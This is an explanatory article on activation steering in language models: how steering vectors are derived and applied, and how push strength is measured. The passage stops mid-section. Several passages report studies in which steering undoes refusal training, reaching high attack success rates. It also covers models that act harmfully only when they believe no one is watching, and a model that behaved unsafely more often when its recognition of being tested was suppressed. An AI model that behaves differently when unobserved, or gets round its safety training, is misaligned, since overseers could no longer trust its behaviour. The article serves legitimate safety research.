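# Activation steering, and whether safety training withstands pushes along persona directions

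## What is activation steering?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. Usually, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's intermediate calculations. This can shift the output towards a topic, mood or personality, or make the model more or less likely to refuse a request. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model went on to call the reader disgusting. After the researchers added a vector made from the words "Love" and "Hate", the model continued the same opening with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

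### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Their tokens average 3.94 characters each on a sample of English text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

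The model first swaps each token for a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and 8,192 in the 70-billion version. The lists then go through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part that works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the current list and adds the result back to it, so the list at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the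 text and runs again.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 of these lists in the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 13 million numbers. Activations last only for that run, whereas the weights come from training and are the same for every prompt.

The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene for two reasons. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector from outside can be added in the same way. Anything added also stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a push at layer 12 can still have an effect at layer 30. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier layers wrote, so a push may not survive intact.

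### Length, direction and similarity

A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, for example with an activation h = (3, 4) and a steering vector v = (2, 0).

The length of h is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5, and the length of v is 2. The direction of v, which doesn't depend on its length, is along the first axis. The projection of h onto that direction is 3, the distance h extends along it. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths: (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 2) = 0.6. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and -1 means opposite.

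Adding v to h gives (5, 4), which raises the projection from 3 to 5 and leaves the other entry unchanged. The push's relative strength is its length divided by the activation's length, which here is 0.4. The same vector can be weak or strong depending on the length of the activation. If the activation were (0.3, 0.4), v would be four times as long as the activation and would dominate the sum.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.2, which would be unremarkable in two dimensions, is far larger than chance would produce. Because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, finding that two vectors are nearly perpendicular proves little. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this weakened an earlier claim that perpendicular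 concept vectors are evidence that models keep unrelated concepts apart.

### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings in 2013. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single gender vector separates the words in each pair. Researchers have since reported directions for many other concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning.

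Lee and colleagues separate two versions of this hypothesis. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction, but this has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models lay out in a circle. In the weak version, some features are directions, which is hard to refute and therefore not very informative. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, layer, concept and test data. In one of their examples, the result depended on the definition of the concept. Researchers trained a small network on the moves of Othello games, then used linear classifiers to read the board from its activations. The classifiers scored 62 to 75% when labelling pieces as black or white, but 99% on the same activations when labelling them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

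Steering does not require the strong version to be true. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that it needs only rough linear structure, stable and common enough that a push along a direction has a predictable effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether this holds for a given trait in a given model.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

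Written out, the basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the steering coefficient, a number that sets the size of the push. To get v, researchers often take the average activation on examples that show a trait and subtract the average on examples that do not.

Fine-tuning, the older way of changing a model, trains it further. This alters the weights, affects every later conversation and is hard to undo. Prompting changes the input, which is quick and takes little effort, though results can depend on the exact wording. Steering changes the activations, and the original model returns as soon as the operator stops adding the vector. Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's possible behaviours to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, a prompt picks the starting point and steering deflects the path. Le and Le (2026) say in *Adversarial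 Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* that steering is appealing partly because an operator can adjust the vector for each use, whereas training aims at one fixed target.

Prompting, like steering, works by changing activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change by having a model write a response under an instruction, running the same response through the model without the instruction, and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. When the instruction was to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user), the size of the difference in a small Llama model varied sharply between tokens, from large to almost zero. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token where it is applied. Heyman and Vandeputte suspect this uniformity is one reason steering still struggles to beat a good prompt.

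Steering and prompting can also reach different internal states. A model accepts only so many tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under mild assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches none of those points. Even a vector built to force a match at one token leads to a mismatch at the next. The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it does not rule out a prompt that produces similar behaviour from a somewhat different activation. But Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open models, and the activations from the best candidates were still far from the steered ones.

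*Genesis Steering* (2026) notes that activation steering requires white-box access, which means being able to read and change a model's activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama can do this, but only the company that runs a hosted chatbot can steer it. Companies use the technique in testing. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but behaved unsafely more often (8% of the time in one trial) when steering suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. They caution that such findings do not prove that an ordinary user could get the same behaviour by prompting.

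### Safety training and its measurement

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Pretraining does not teach it to refuse a request for help with a crime, so developers add safety training afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, call the result brittle because adversarial prompts can get round it and later fine-tuning can weaken it, even when the new data is harmless. They also cite evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response.

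Researchers test refusal by sending a model harmful requests and measuring the share that get a response judged unsafe, called the attack success rate (ASR). *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 380 requests in eight areas, from medicine to violence. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 3.3% with no persona and no steering. A steered model's ASR is meaningful only when compared with a baseline like this one.

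Experiments of this size produce thousands of responses, so another model usually judges them. *Persona Non Grata* used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that marks each response safe or unsafe. Herbster and colleagues had a large model score each response from 0 to 100 on both the trait under study and coherence. Both automated judges and people make mistakes. When three people labelled 100 of the *Persona Non Grata* responses, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and three automated judges reached 0.665 on a larger set. That is good agreement, but a gap of two or three percentage points between conditions could still be labelling noise. A separate coherence score helps because a hard push can make a model's output incoherent, and a classifier may mark incoherent text as unsafe even though it would not help anyone do harm.

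### Where the technique came from

By the mid-2010s, researchers working on image generators had found that they could put a smile on a face by shifting the picture's internal representation along a certain direction. The term "steering vector" for language models goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). They kept the weights of a small GPT-2 model fixed and, for each of several hundred sentences, searched for a vector that would make the model produce exactly that sentence. Adding the vector in the middle layers recovered the sentences almost perfectly, while adding it just before the output mostly failed.

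They also found that averages of these vectors were meaningful. Subtracting the average for negative review sentences from the average for positive ones gave an offset that turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". The sentence did not change at a multiplier of 1.0 and became positive at 1.5. At higher values, outputs often began to repeat themselves. So the first paper to use the term already showed that a push can be too weak to do anything or strong enough to damage the text, a problem that complicates later work.

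Three papers in 2023 turned this into a general method. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), Li, Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on each attention head of a Llama model to tell true answers from false ones. The best classifier was 83.3% accurate, even though the model itself often gave false answers. They then shifted the most informative heads in the "true" direction during generation. On a test built around common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Llama, from 32.5% to 65.1%, though large shifts made the answers less helpful.

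Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues published in August, needed no classifiers or search. It subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, scales the difference, and adds it to the activations of a new run. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of a GPT-2 model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to reading concepts from activations as well as controlling them, and covered honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

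By that point researchers were also steering the traits that safety training is meant to instil, and steering can work against those traits. *Genesis Steering* describes vectors that make models refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Herbster and colleagues use steering as a defence, to restore honesty in a model instructed to deceive. Ostermann and colleagues list how steering interacts with safety training among the field's open problems.

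Personas are a natural place to study that interaction. Steering a model towards a character or personality trait does not explicitly target refusal, and operators have ordinary reasons to do it, such as wanting a warmer or more conscientious assistant. Li and colleagues observe in *Persona Non Grata* that safety tests of personas have almost always set the persona by prompt. It is much less clear whether safety training holds when someone changes the model's activations directly.

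## How is a steering vector derived?

Most steering vectors are the difference between two average activations, but a direction can also come from a classifier, a separately trained network, gradient descent or the model's own weights. These methods need different data, and a direction that detects a trait well may still be poor at steering the model towards it.

### Difference of means

The basic method has six steps:

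1. Write positive examples, which show the trait, and negative examples, which do not.
2. Run every example through the model.
3. Record the activation at one chosen layer and one chosen token.
4. Average the positive activations, then average the negative ones.
5. Subtract the negative average from the positive average.
6. Divide the result by its own length, which gives a vector of length 1.

With μ₊ for the positive average and μ₋ for the negative one, the steering vector is

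v = μ₊ − μ₋

and the unit vector is v / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

Suppose the positive examples have activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the negative ones (1, 1) and (0, 1). The averages are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), so the difference is (2, 0) and the unit vector is (1, 0). The second coordinate, which might stand for the topic, cancels because it is the same in all four examples.

Some researchers skip the sixth step. A steering coefficient of 1 then moves an activation by the average gap between the two groups, which is 2 here, instead of by 1. Coefficients from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same convention.

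The subtraction also discards the positions of the two groups, so adding 100 to the first coordinate of all four examples would leave v unchanged. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a major limitation that results from this, which is that adding v does not account for how much of the behaviour a prompt already produces. The same coefficient can therefore have different results on different prompts.

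### Contrastive activation addition

The standard version is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Many later papers cite it under the first author's former name, Rimsky. Turner and colleagues had made each vector from a single pair of prompts, and the results varied with the behaviour and the prompt. CAA reduces the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

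The examples are multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. The positive example is this question followed by the letter for "yes", and the negative example ends with the letter for "no" instead. This pair belongs to a set on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from developers. The other sets cover refusal, sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AIs.

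For each pair, the researchers record the activation at the answer letter and subtract the negative example's activation from the positive example's. The steering vector is the average of these differences. The activation at a single letter can reflect the whole question because attention has already brought in information from the earlier tokens, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains.

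Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one overall average from the other, but pairing ensures that every topic, length and turn of phrase appears equally often on both sides. Only the answer letter still differs. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the letter is A or B. If the positive answer were always A, the vector would partly encode "A rather than B", so each letter has to be the positive answer about half the time.

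Panickssery and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 when they added the vector and 0.45 when they subtracted it. For refusal, the corresponding figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.56. The sycophancy score fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 when they added the vector and 0.56 when they subtracted it. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

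### Principal components and linear probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It needs examples, but they don't have to be labeled for the trait. On the four toy activations it gives the same axis as the difference of means, because nothing else varies. If the examples instead cover two topics, the positives might be (2, 11) and (3, −9) and the negatives (1, 11) and (0, −9). The difference of means is still (2, 0), but the main principal component is now the second axis, which represents the topic. Researchers can avoid this by running PCA on the differences within matched pairs. They still have to work out which end of the axis corresponds to the trait, because PCA doesn't determine the sign.

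A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It learns a weight for each coordinate, adds up the weighted coordinates and predicts the trait if the total is high enough. The weights form a vector, so a researcher can steer with it. The software often rescales each coordinate by its spread before training, and the weights then need converting back to the original scale. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used probes to predict and steer the kinds of event in generated stories, and converted the weights by dividing each one by the spread of its coordinate.

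The best direction for detecting a trait may differ from the direction in which the trait moves the activation. Suppose a trait adds 2 to the first coordinate, while changes of topic shift both coordinates by the same varying amount. The topic then obscures the trait in the first coordinate, but subtracting the second coordinate removes the topic's effect, so a good probe learns weights of (1, −1). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which the trait doesn't affect. With topics balanced, the difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the trait moves the activation.

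In real models, a direction that works well as a probe does not always work well for steering. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* picked two models for a pilot, Gemma because probes read its activations best and OLMo because its activations added most to what the text alone could predict. Steering along the probe direction changed the stories both ways in OLMo, but not in Gemma at any setting the researchers tried. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites Frising and Balcells, who found directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) that worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors.

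Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* compares three ways to raise and lower each of the Big Five traits in small Llama models: activation addition with a difference-of-means vector, steering along a probe direction, and directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction. Only activation addition reliably moved traits both ways, while the other two gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, which seems to report the same experiments, gives activation addition a gain of about 25% in average judge score at the best layer. All three methods peaked at the same layers, so the choice of layer does not explain why activation addition did better.

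The ablation result is less surprising than the probe result, because ablation sets the component to zero whatever its previous value and so can't be adjusted to produce more of a trait. Even the best method did not work equally well on all five traits. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. The experiments covered only small models from one family, and probe steering did work on OLMo's stories, so the results do not rule out probe steering elsewhere.

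Probes can still help decide where to steer. Panickssery and colleagues point out that *Inference-Time Intervention* used probes to pick attention heads, then shifted them along a difference of means, the line between the average true and average false activations.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature and often has a recognisable meaning, such as a colour or a programming language. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but once someone has released one for a model, a researcher can look for a suitable feature without writing contrasting examples.

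A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not contain the feature needed for steering. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* collects evidence of this. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model's activations using ordinary pretraining text, and the SAEs did not contain the model's refusal direction.

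Choosing among features that do exist can also be hard. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presented ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. Only one feature in each group had a steering effect on the test prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features looked related to blue. Telling them apart required looking more closely at the text that activated each feature and at what that feature fed into later in the model.

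Using an SAE to break an existing steering vector into features gives a misleading picture of what the vector contains. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* gives two reasons. An SAE is trained on ordinary activations, and a steering vector is unlike them because it is a difference between activations. A steering vector may also point away from some features, but an SAE can only add features in positive amounts. For example, the SAE's breakdown of a vector for "more formal and less friendly" could leave out "less friendly".

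### Vectors optimised on a single example

Researchers can also find a steering vector by gradient descent, the procedure used to train models. They freeze the model's weights and repeatedly adjust the vector to make the model more likely to produce a chosen response, or less likely to produce an unwanted one. Subramani and colleagues found their sentence vectors this way. The method needs a target response and more computation than averaging, but it can work from one example.

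Optimising a steering vector is useful when nobody has examples of the behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used models that earlier researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that no one was watching. The goal was to find this hidden behaviour using only prompts on which the model behaves well. The earlier researchers had tried CAA, but both adding and subtracting their vector led to harmful choices. Adding the best vector optimised on one harmless example switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of test prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action on 83.4% of prompts where it had behaved badly. However, adding it sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect, switching 15.9% of the harmful choices to harmless ones.

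Results depended heavily on which example the researchers used. They also optimised 24 vectors against refusal in a small Gemma model and tested them on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The best had an attack success rate of 96.9%, but only three exceeded 70%. Another method, MELBO, drops the target response as well and searches for any vector that substantially changes the model's behaviour. It can find behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but its developers had to examine 32 vectors to find two that reduced refusal.

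In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and do less damage to text quality. Hewitt's experiments also show that such vectors can behave oddly. In one, a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the coefficient. In another, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

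If a direction can produce four behaviours at four strengths, producing one of them at one strength does not show that the direction represents that behaviour. One reply is that gradient descent can find artificial directions that the model never uses, whereas a difference of means comes from activations the model produced. Hewitt rejects this, arguing that an average over many activations is also unnatural, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. The experiments show that a single direction can produce several behaviours in ordinary language models, but not that a typical difference of means does so. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

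### Output vectors of single neurons

The part of each layer that processes each token separately contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. This is the same operation as steering, h + αv, except that the context sets α. The fixed vector is stored in the model's weights, so a researcher can copy it and use it as a steering vector without training or labelled examples.

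Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The method still requires finding the right neuron. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what their vectors contributed to the model's output. The chosen neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, another case where performance at detection and steering differed.

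Researchers had largely given up on single neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The sign of the activation still needs checking, since the "John" neuron works through negative activations. The vector that promotes "John" is therefore the reverse of the one stored in the weights.

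### What else a vector can pick up

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, whether or not the researcher intended it. If the honest examples are longer than the dishonest ones, the vector will partly encode length. In the toy case, raising the second coordinate of both positive examples from 1 to 3 changes the difference from (2, 0) to (2, 2), and the new second coordinate has nothing to do with the trait. Adding more examples with the same imbalance does not help, because the imbalance remains in the average.

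Matched pairs are the main remedy, and simple examples can make better pairs than realistic ones. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a small Qwen model that tended to get stuck in loops when doing mathematics. Zhi Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit amounts to activation steering along a fixed direction. Astra built the direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition. This worked much better than a direction built from the model's real outputs, probably because real outputs that loop differ from those that don't in many other ways.

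The kind of example used to derive a vector also matters, even when every example concerns the same trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) compares nine ways of extracting vectors in four open models. The examples were instructions to take risks in a task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of a risk-taking disposition, and Big Five profiles. The paper tests whether each vector changed the model's answers to a questionnaire about its appetite for risk, and whether it changed the model's behaviour. Largely separate directions affected the answers and the behaviour. A researcher who derived a "risk-taking" vector from descriptions and tested it only by questionnaire could easily conclude too much about behaviour.

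Kocielnik and colleagues also tested how much the vectors overlapped by removing one vector's direction from another and steering with what was left. Vectors made from risk dispositions kept an average of 72% of their effect on self-reports when the researchers removed one other family of questionnaire-related directions at a time. When they removed all the other families together, only 7% of the effect remained, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Removing only one suspected source of overlap can therefore make a vector seem more independent than it is. Personality vectors may overlap in the same way. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites a finding by Bhandari and colleagues that Big Five steering directions are not independent of one another.

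Uneven variance causes a different problem. Suppose a trait shifts one coordinate by 2, and that coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 1. Another coordinate is unrelated to the trait but has a standard deviation of 50. With 200 unmatched examples on each side, chance will typically make the two averages differ by about 0.1 in the first coordinate and about 5 in the second. The vector could come out as (2, 5), which is mostly noise.

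Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In this example it means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns (2, 5) into (2, 0.1). The second number is now no bigger than chance would produce, so the researcher can drop it and convert only the first back to the original scale. Some methods divide by the variance instead, which produces the direction of a classical linear classifier and brings back the drawback of probes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses both the averages of activations and the way they vary together. Its method scored higher than CAA and five other steering methods in all three models tested. For most tasks, the ratings combined the strength of the concept with fluency and instruction-following.

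None of these remedies guarantees a clean vector, so researchers test it on material that wasn't used to make it. CAA vectors, for example, come from the answer letters A and B, so they might encode something about answering multiple-choice questions, which another multiple-choice test could miss. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also steered the model on open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers. When they asked about eating only dessert at every meal, adding the sycophancy vector produced a reply that it was a great idea, and subtracting the vector produced a recommendation to eat a balanced diet.

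Researchers can also look for text that matches the vector. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to take a direction and write text whose activations have the highest possible cosine similarity with it. If a supposed honesty vector produced several long formal letters, a researcher would have reason to suspect contamination. Anyone can check the match by running the text through the original model. The method identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as an existing tool that describes activations in words. But it shows which text aligns with a direction, which is closer to what a probe measures than to the effect of adding the vector.

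### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own activations, so the same examples give a different vector at each one. To choose a layer, researchers usually run a sweep, deriving a vector at every layer, steering with each in turn, and keeping the layer with the largest effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that the effect peaked at layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. The peak was in a similar place for all seven behaviours they tested.

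One clue to why is that, in early layers, activations from the refusal examples separated only by answer letter. At layer 10 of the smaller model, they suddenly began to separate by whether the answer was a refusal. A vector from an earlier layer would therefore capture little of the behaviour. Adding a vector very late leaves few layers to act on the change, which fits Subramani and colleagues' finding that doing so just before the output mostly failed.

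Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer using the same 50 held-out questions they used to test the vector. Picking the best of many layers this way makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new questions. The bias is probably small here, because neighbouring layers worked nearly as well and the same layer worked for every behaviour. It would be safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report results on another.

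The score used in the sweep also matters, because a vector that ruins the output may look effective. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measures how much the share of responses in a target style changes between negative and positive coefficients. Responses that fit neither style stay in the total, so a layer where the text becomes incoherent gets a lower score. The paper then looks for runs of neighbouring layers that score well on several topics, so a chance high score at a single layer is less likely to count.

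Many researchers fix a layer near the middle instead of sweeping all of them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses layer 15 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whatever the concept. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* chose the layer where a probe best predicted the target event. This takes less compute than steering at every layer, but it relies on the assumption that steering works well where probes predict well.

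The best layer for steering can depend on the trait. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but in Qwen2.5-7B they used layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. Their choices varied far more for formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, they used layer 9 to control the number of bullet points and layer 39 to control the number of highlighted sections. The best layer can also shift with the prompts used to find it, so a layer that worked in one study may not be the best choice in another.

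## How is the vector applied, and how strong is the push?

After selecting a vector and a layer, a researcher still has to choose an operation, decide which tokens to change and set the size of the push. Size causes the most trouble when comparing experiments, because the same coefficient can overwhelm one model and barely affect another.

### Addition, removal and rotation

The earlier activation h = (3, 4) has length 5, and a steering vector v = (1, 0) has length 1. Their cosine similarity is still 0.6.

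Addition, the basic operation h′ = h + αv, gives (5, 4) when α = 2. It moves every activation equally far.

Removal, or directional ablation, deletes the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The projection h · v is 3, so the result is (0, 4). Activation capping is a gentler related method that moves an activation only when its component along v leaves a set range.

Rotation turns the activation towards v while keeping its length. Let r be the length of h, u the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to v, and γ the desired cosine similarity. Then

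h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²) u)

For γ = 0.8, rotation gives 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which keeps the activation's length at 5 but shrinks its second coordinate from 4 to 3. Addition can reach the same direction with α = 2.33, but the result is (5.33, 4), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged and increases the length to 6.67.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a fixed plane. One argument for this is that activation vectors get longer with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length can be unstable at one layer and ineffective at another.

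Researchers usually apply these operations to a finished model, although preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning instead.

### Layers and tokens

The simplest choice is to steer at a single layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searched for the best layer in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the seven behaviours from the original contrastive activation addition work. Raj tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then tested nine neighbouring layers with coefficients from −2 to 2. The best layers were 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 of 32 in Mistral, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Copying a layer number, or even a fraction of the depth, from one model family to another could therefore miss the most effective layers.

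Some researchers steer at several layers, and these pushes accumulate because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add. Adding the same unit vector at each of ten layers can leave ten units of it in the stream by the tenth, so a coefficient used at one layer isn't comparable with a coefficient used at ten.

The total push also depends on which tokens are steered. Raj steers every token from the start of the answer onward. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, steers only the last token of the prompt, and attention carries the effect to later tokens.

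Bhandari and Wade (2026) show in *Steering Under Compression* that the choice of which positions to steer can hide damage. They steered only the last position at each step of generation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored the model in a single pass, so it received one push per question. Accuracy stayed flat at every coefficient they tried. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A flat MMLU score under last-token steering is therefore weak evidence that a push is harmless in a long response.

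### Several vectors at once

A persona may combine several traits. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues build such personas by adding several Big Five vectors at once, reversing a vector's sign when the persona should be low in that trait. Two personas with the same trait profile receive identical pushes, so any difference in their behaviour must come from the wording of the prompt.

Adding more vectors usually makes the push longer. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so the sum of k perpendicular unit vectors has length √k. If the trait vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, a five-trait persona would push the activations about 2.24 times as far as a one-trait persona at the same α.

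If the five vectors overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between each pair, their sum has length 3, and its component along each trait is 1.8 instead of 1. Vectors that point away from each other partly cancel. Unless researchers rescale the sum, a complex persona may weaken refusal more than a simple one because the push is stronger, whatever its traits.

### Why relative strength matters

Each layer of a modern transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that this makes the layer's computation depend far more on an activation's direction than on its length. The effect of a push therefore depends mainly on how far it turns the activation.

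A push perpendicular to the activation turns it by an angle whose tangent is the push's relative strength (push length divided by activation length). A push of length 1 turns an activation of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees, but one of length 1,000 by only about 0.06 degrees. Turning the longer activation by 5.7 degrees would take a push of length 100.

Activations in real models differ in length by nearly this much. Bhandari and Wade measured the average length at one middle layer in each of four models. The last column below is calculated from their measurements.

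| Model | Layer | Average activation length | Turn from a perpendicular push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 9.4 | 6.1° |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 10.4 | 5.5° |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 267.1 | 0.21° |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 403.3 | 0.14° |

Gemma 2's activations were about 43 times as long as Llama's. If an experiment pushes both models along a persona direction using unit vectors and the same α, the push on Gemma 2 is about 43 times weaker relative to the length of its activations.

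Gemma 3's activations appear to be longer still. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the vectors for individual concepts at layer 37 of the 27-billion-weight version had an average length of 4,664, and most experiments multiplied them by 4. These vectors are differences between activations, and if two activations differ by 4,664, at least one must have a length of 2,332 or more. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) kept its Gemma 3 steering vectors at their original length, instead of rescaling them to 1, because the model's activations were so long.

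### Measuring the length of an activation

Activations grow with depth, so a single figure for each model is not enough. *Angular Steering* reports exponential growth in every model tested, at rates that differ even within a model family. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), the average activation length increased 8.8-fold across the five layers studied in a Llama model, compared with 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 3.7-fold in Pythia, two older open models.

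The numerical precision of the model's weights can matter as much as the layer. *Rule vs. Consequence* gives a length of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model with its weights compressed to four bits, compared with about 50 at ordinary 16-bit precision. A length measured at one precision may therefore be badly wrong for the other.

Including the first token when averaging activation length also makes the push look relatively weaker than it is for the rest of the text, because that token's activation can be much longer than the others. In the Qwen 3.5 models covered by *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), it reached between 3.4 and 5.7 times their length.

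For a given layer and setup, activation lengths are fairly stable in some models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured them on 5,918 question-answer pairs. In the layers of Llama-3.1-8B after the third, the standard deviation was 2% to 8% of the average length. Lengths vary more in Gemma models, so the average is a less accurate estimate of any one activation's length.

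Researchers can avoid the average by scaling each push to the activation it is about to change:

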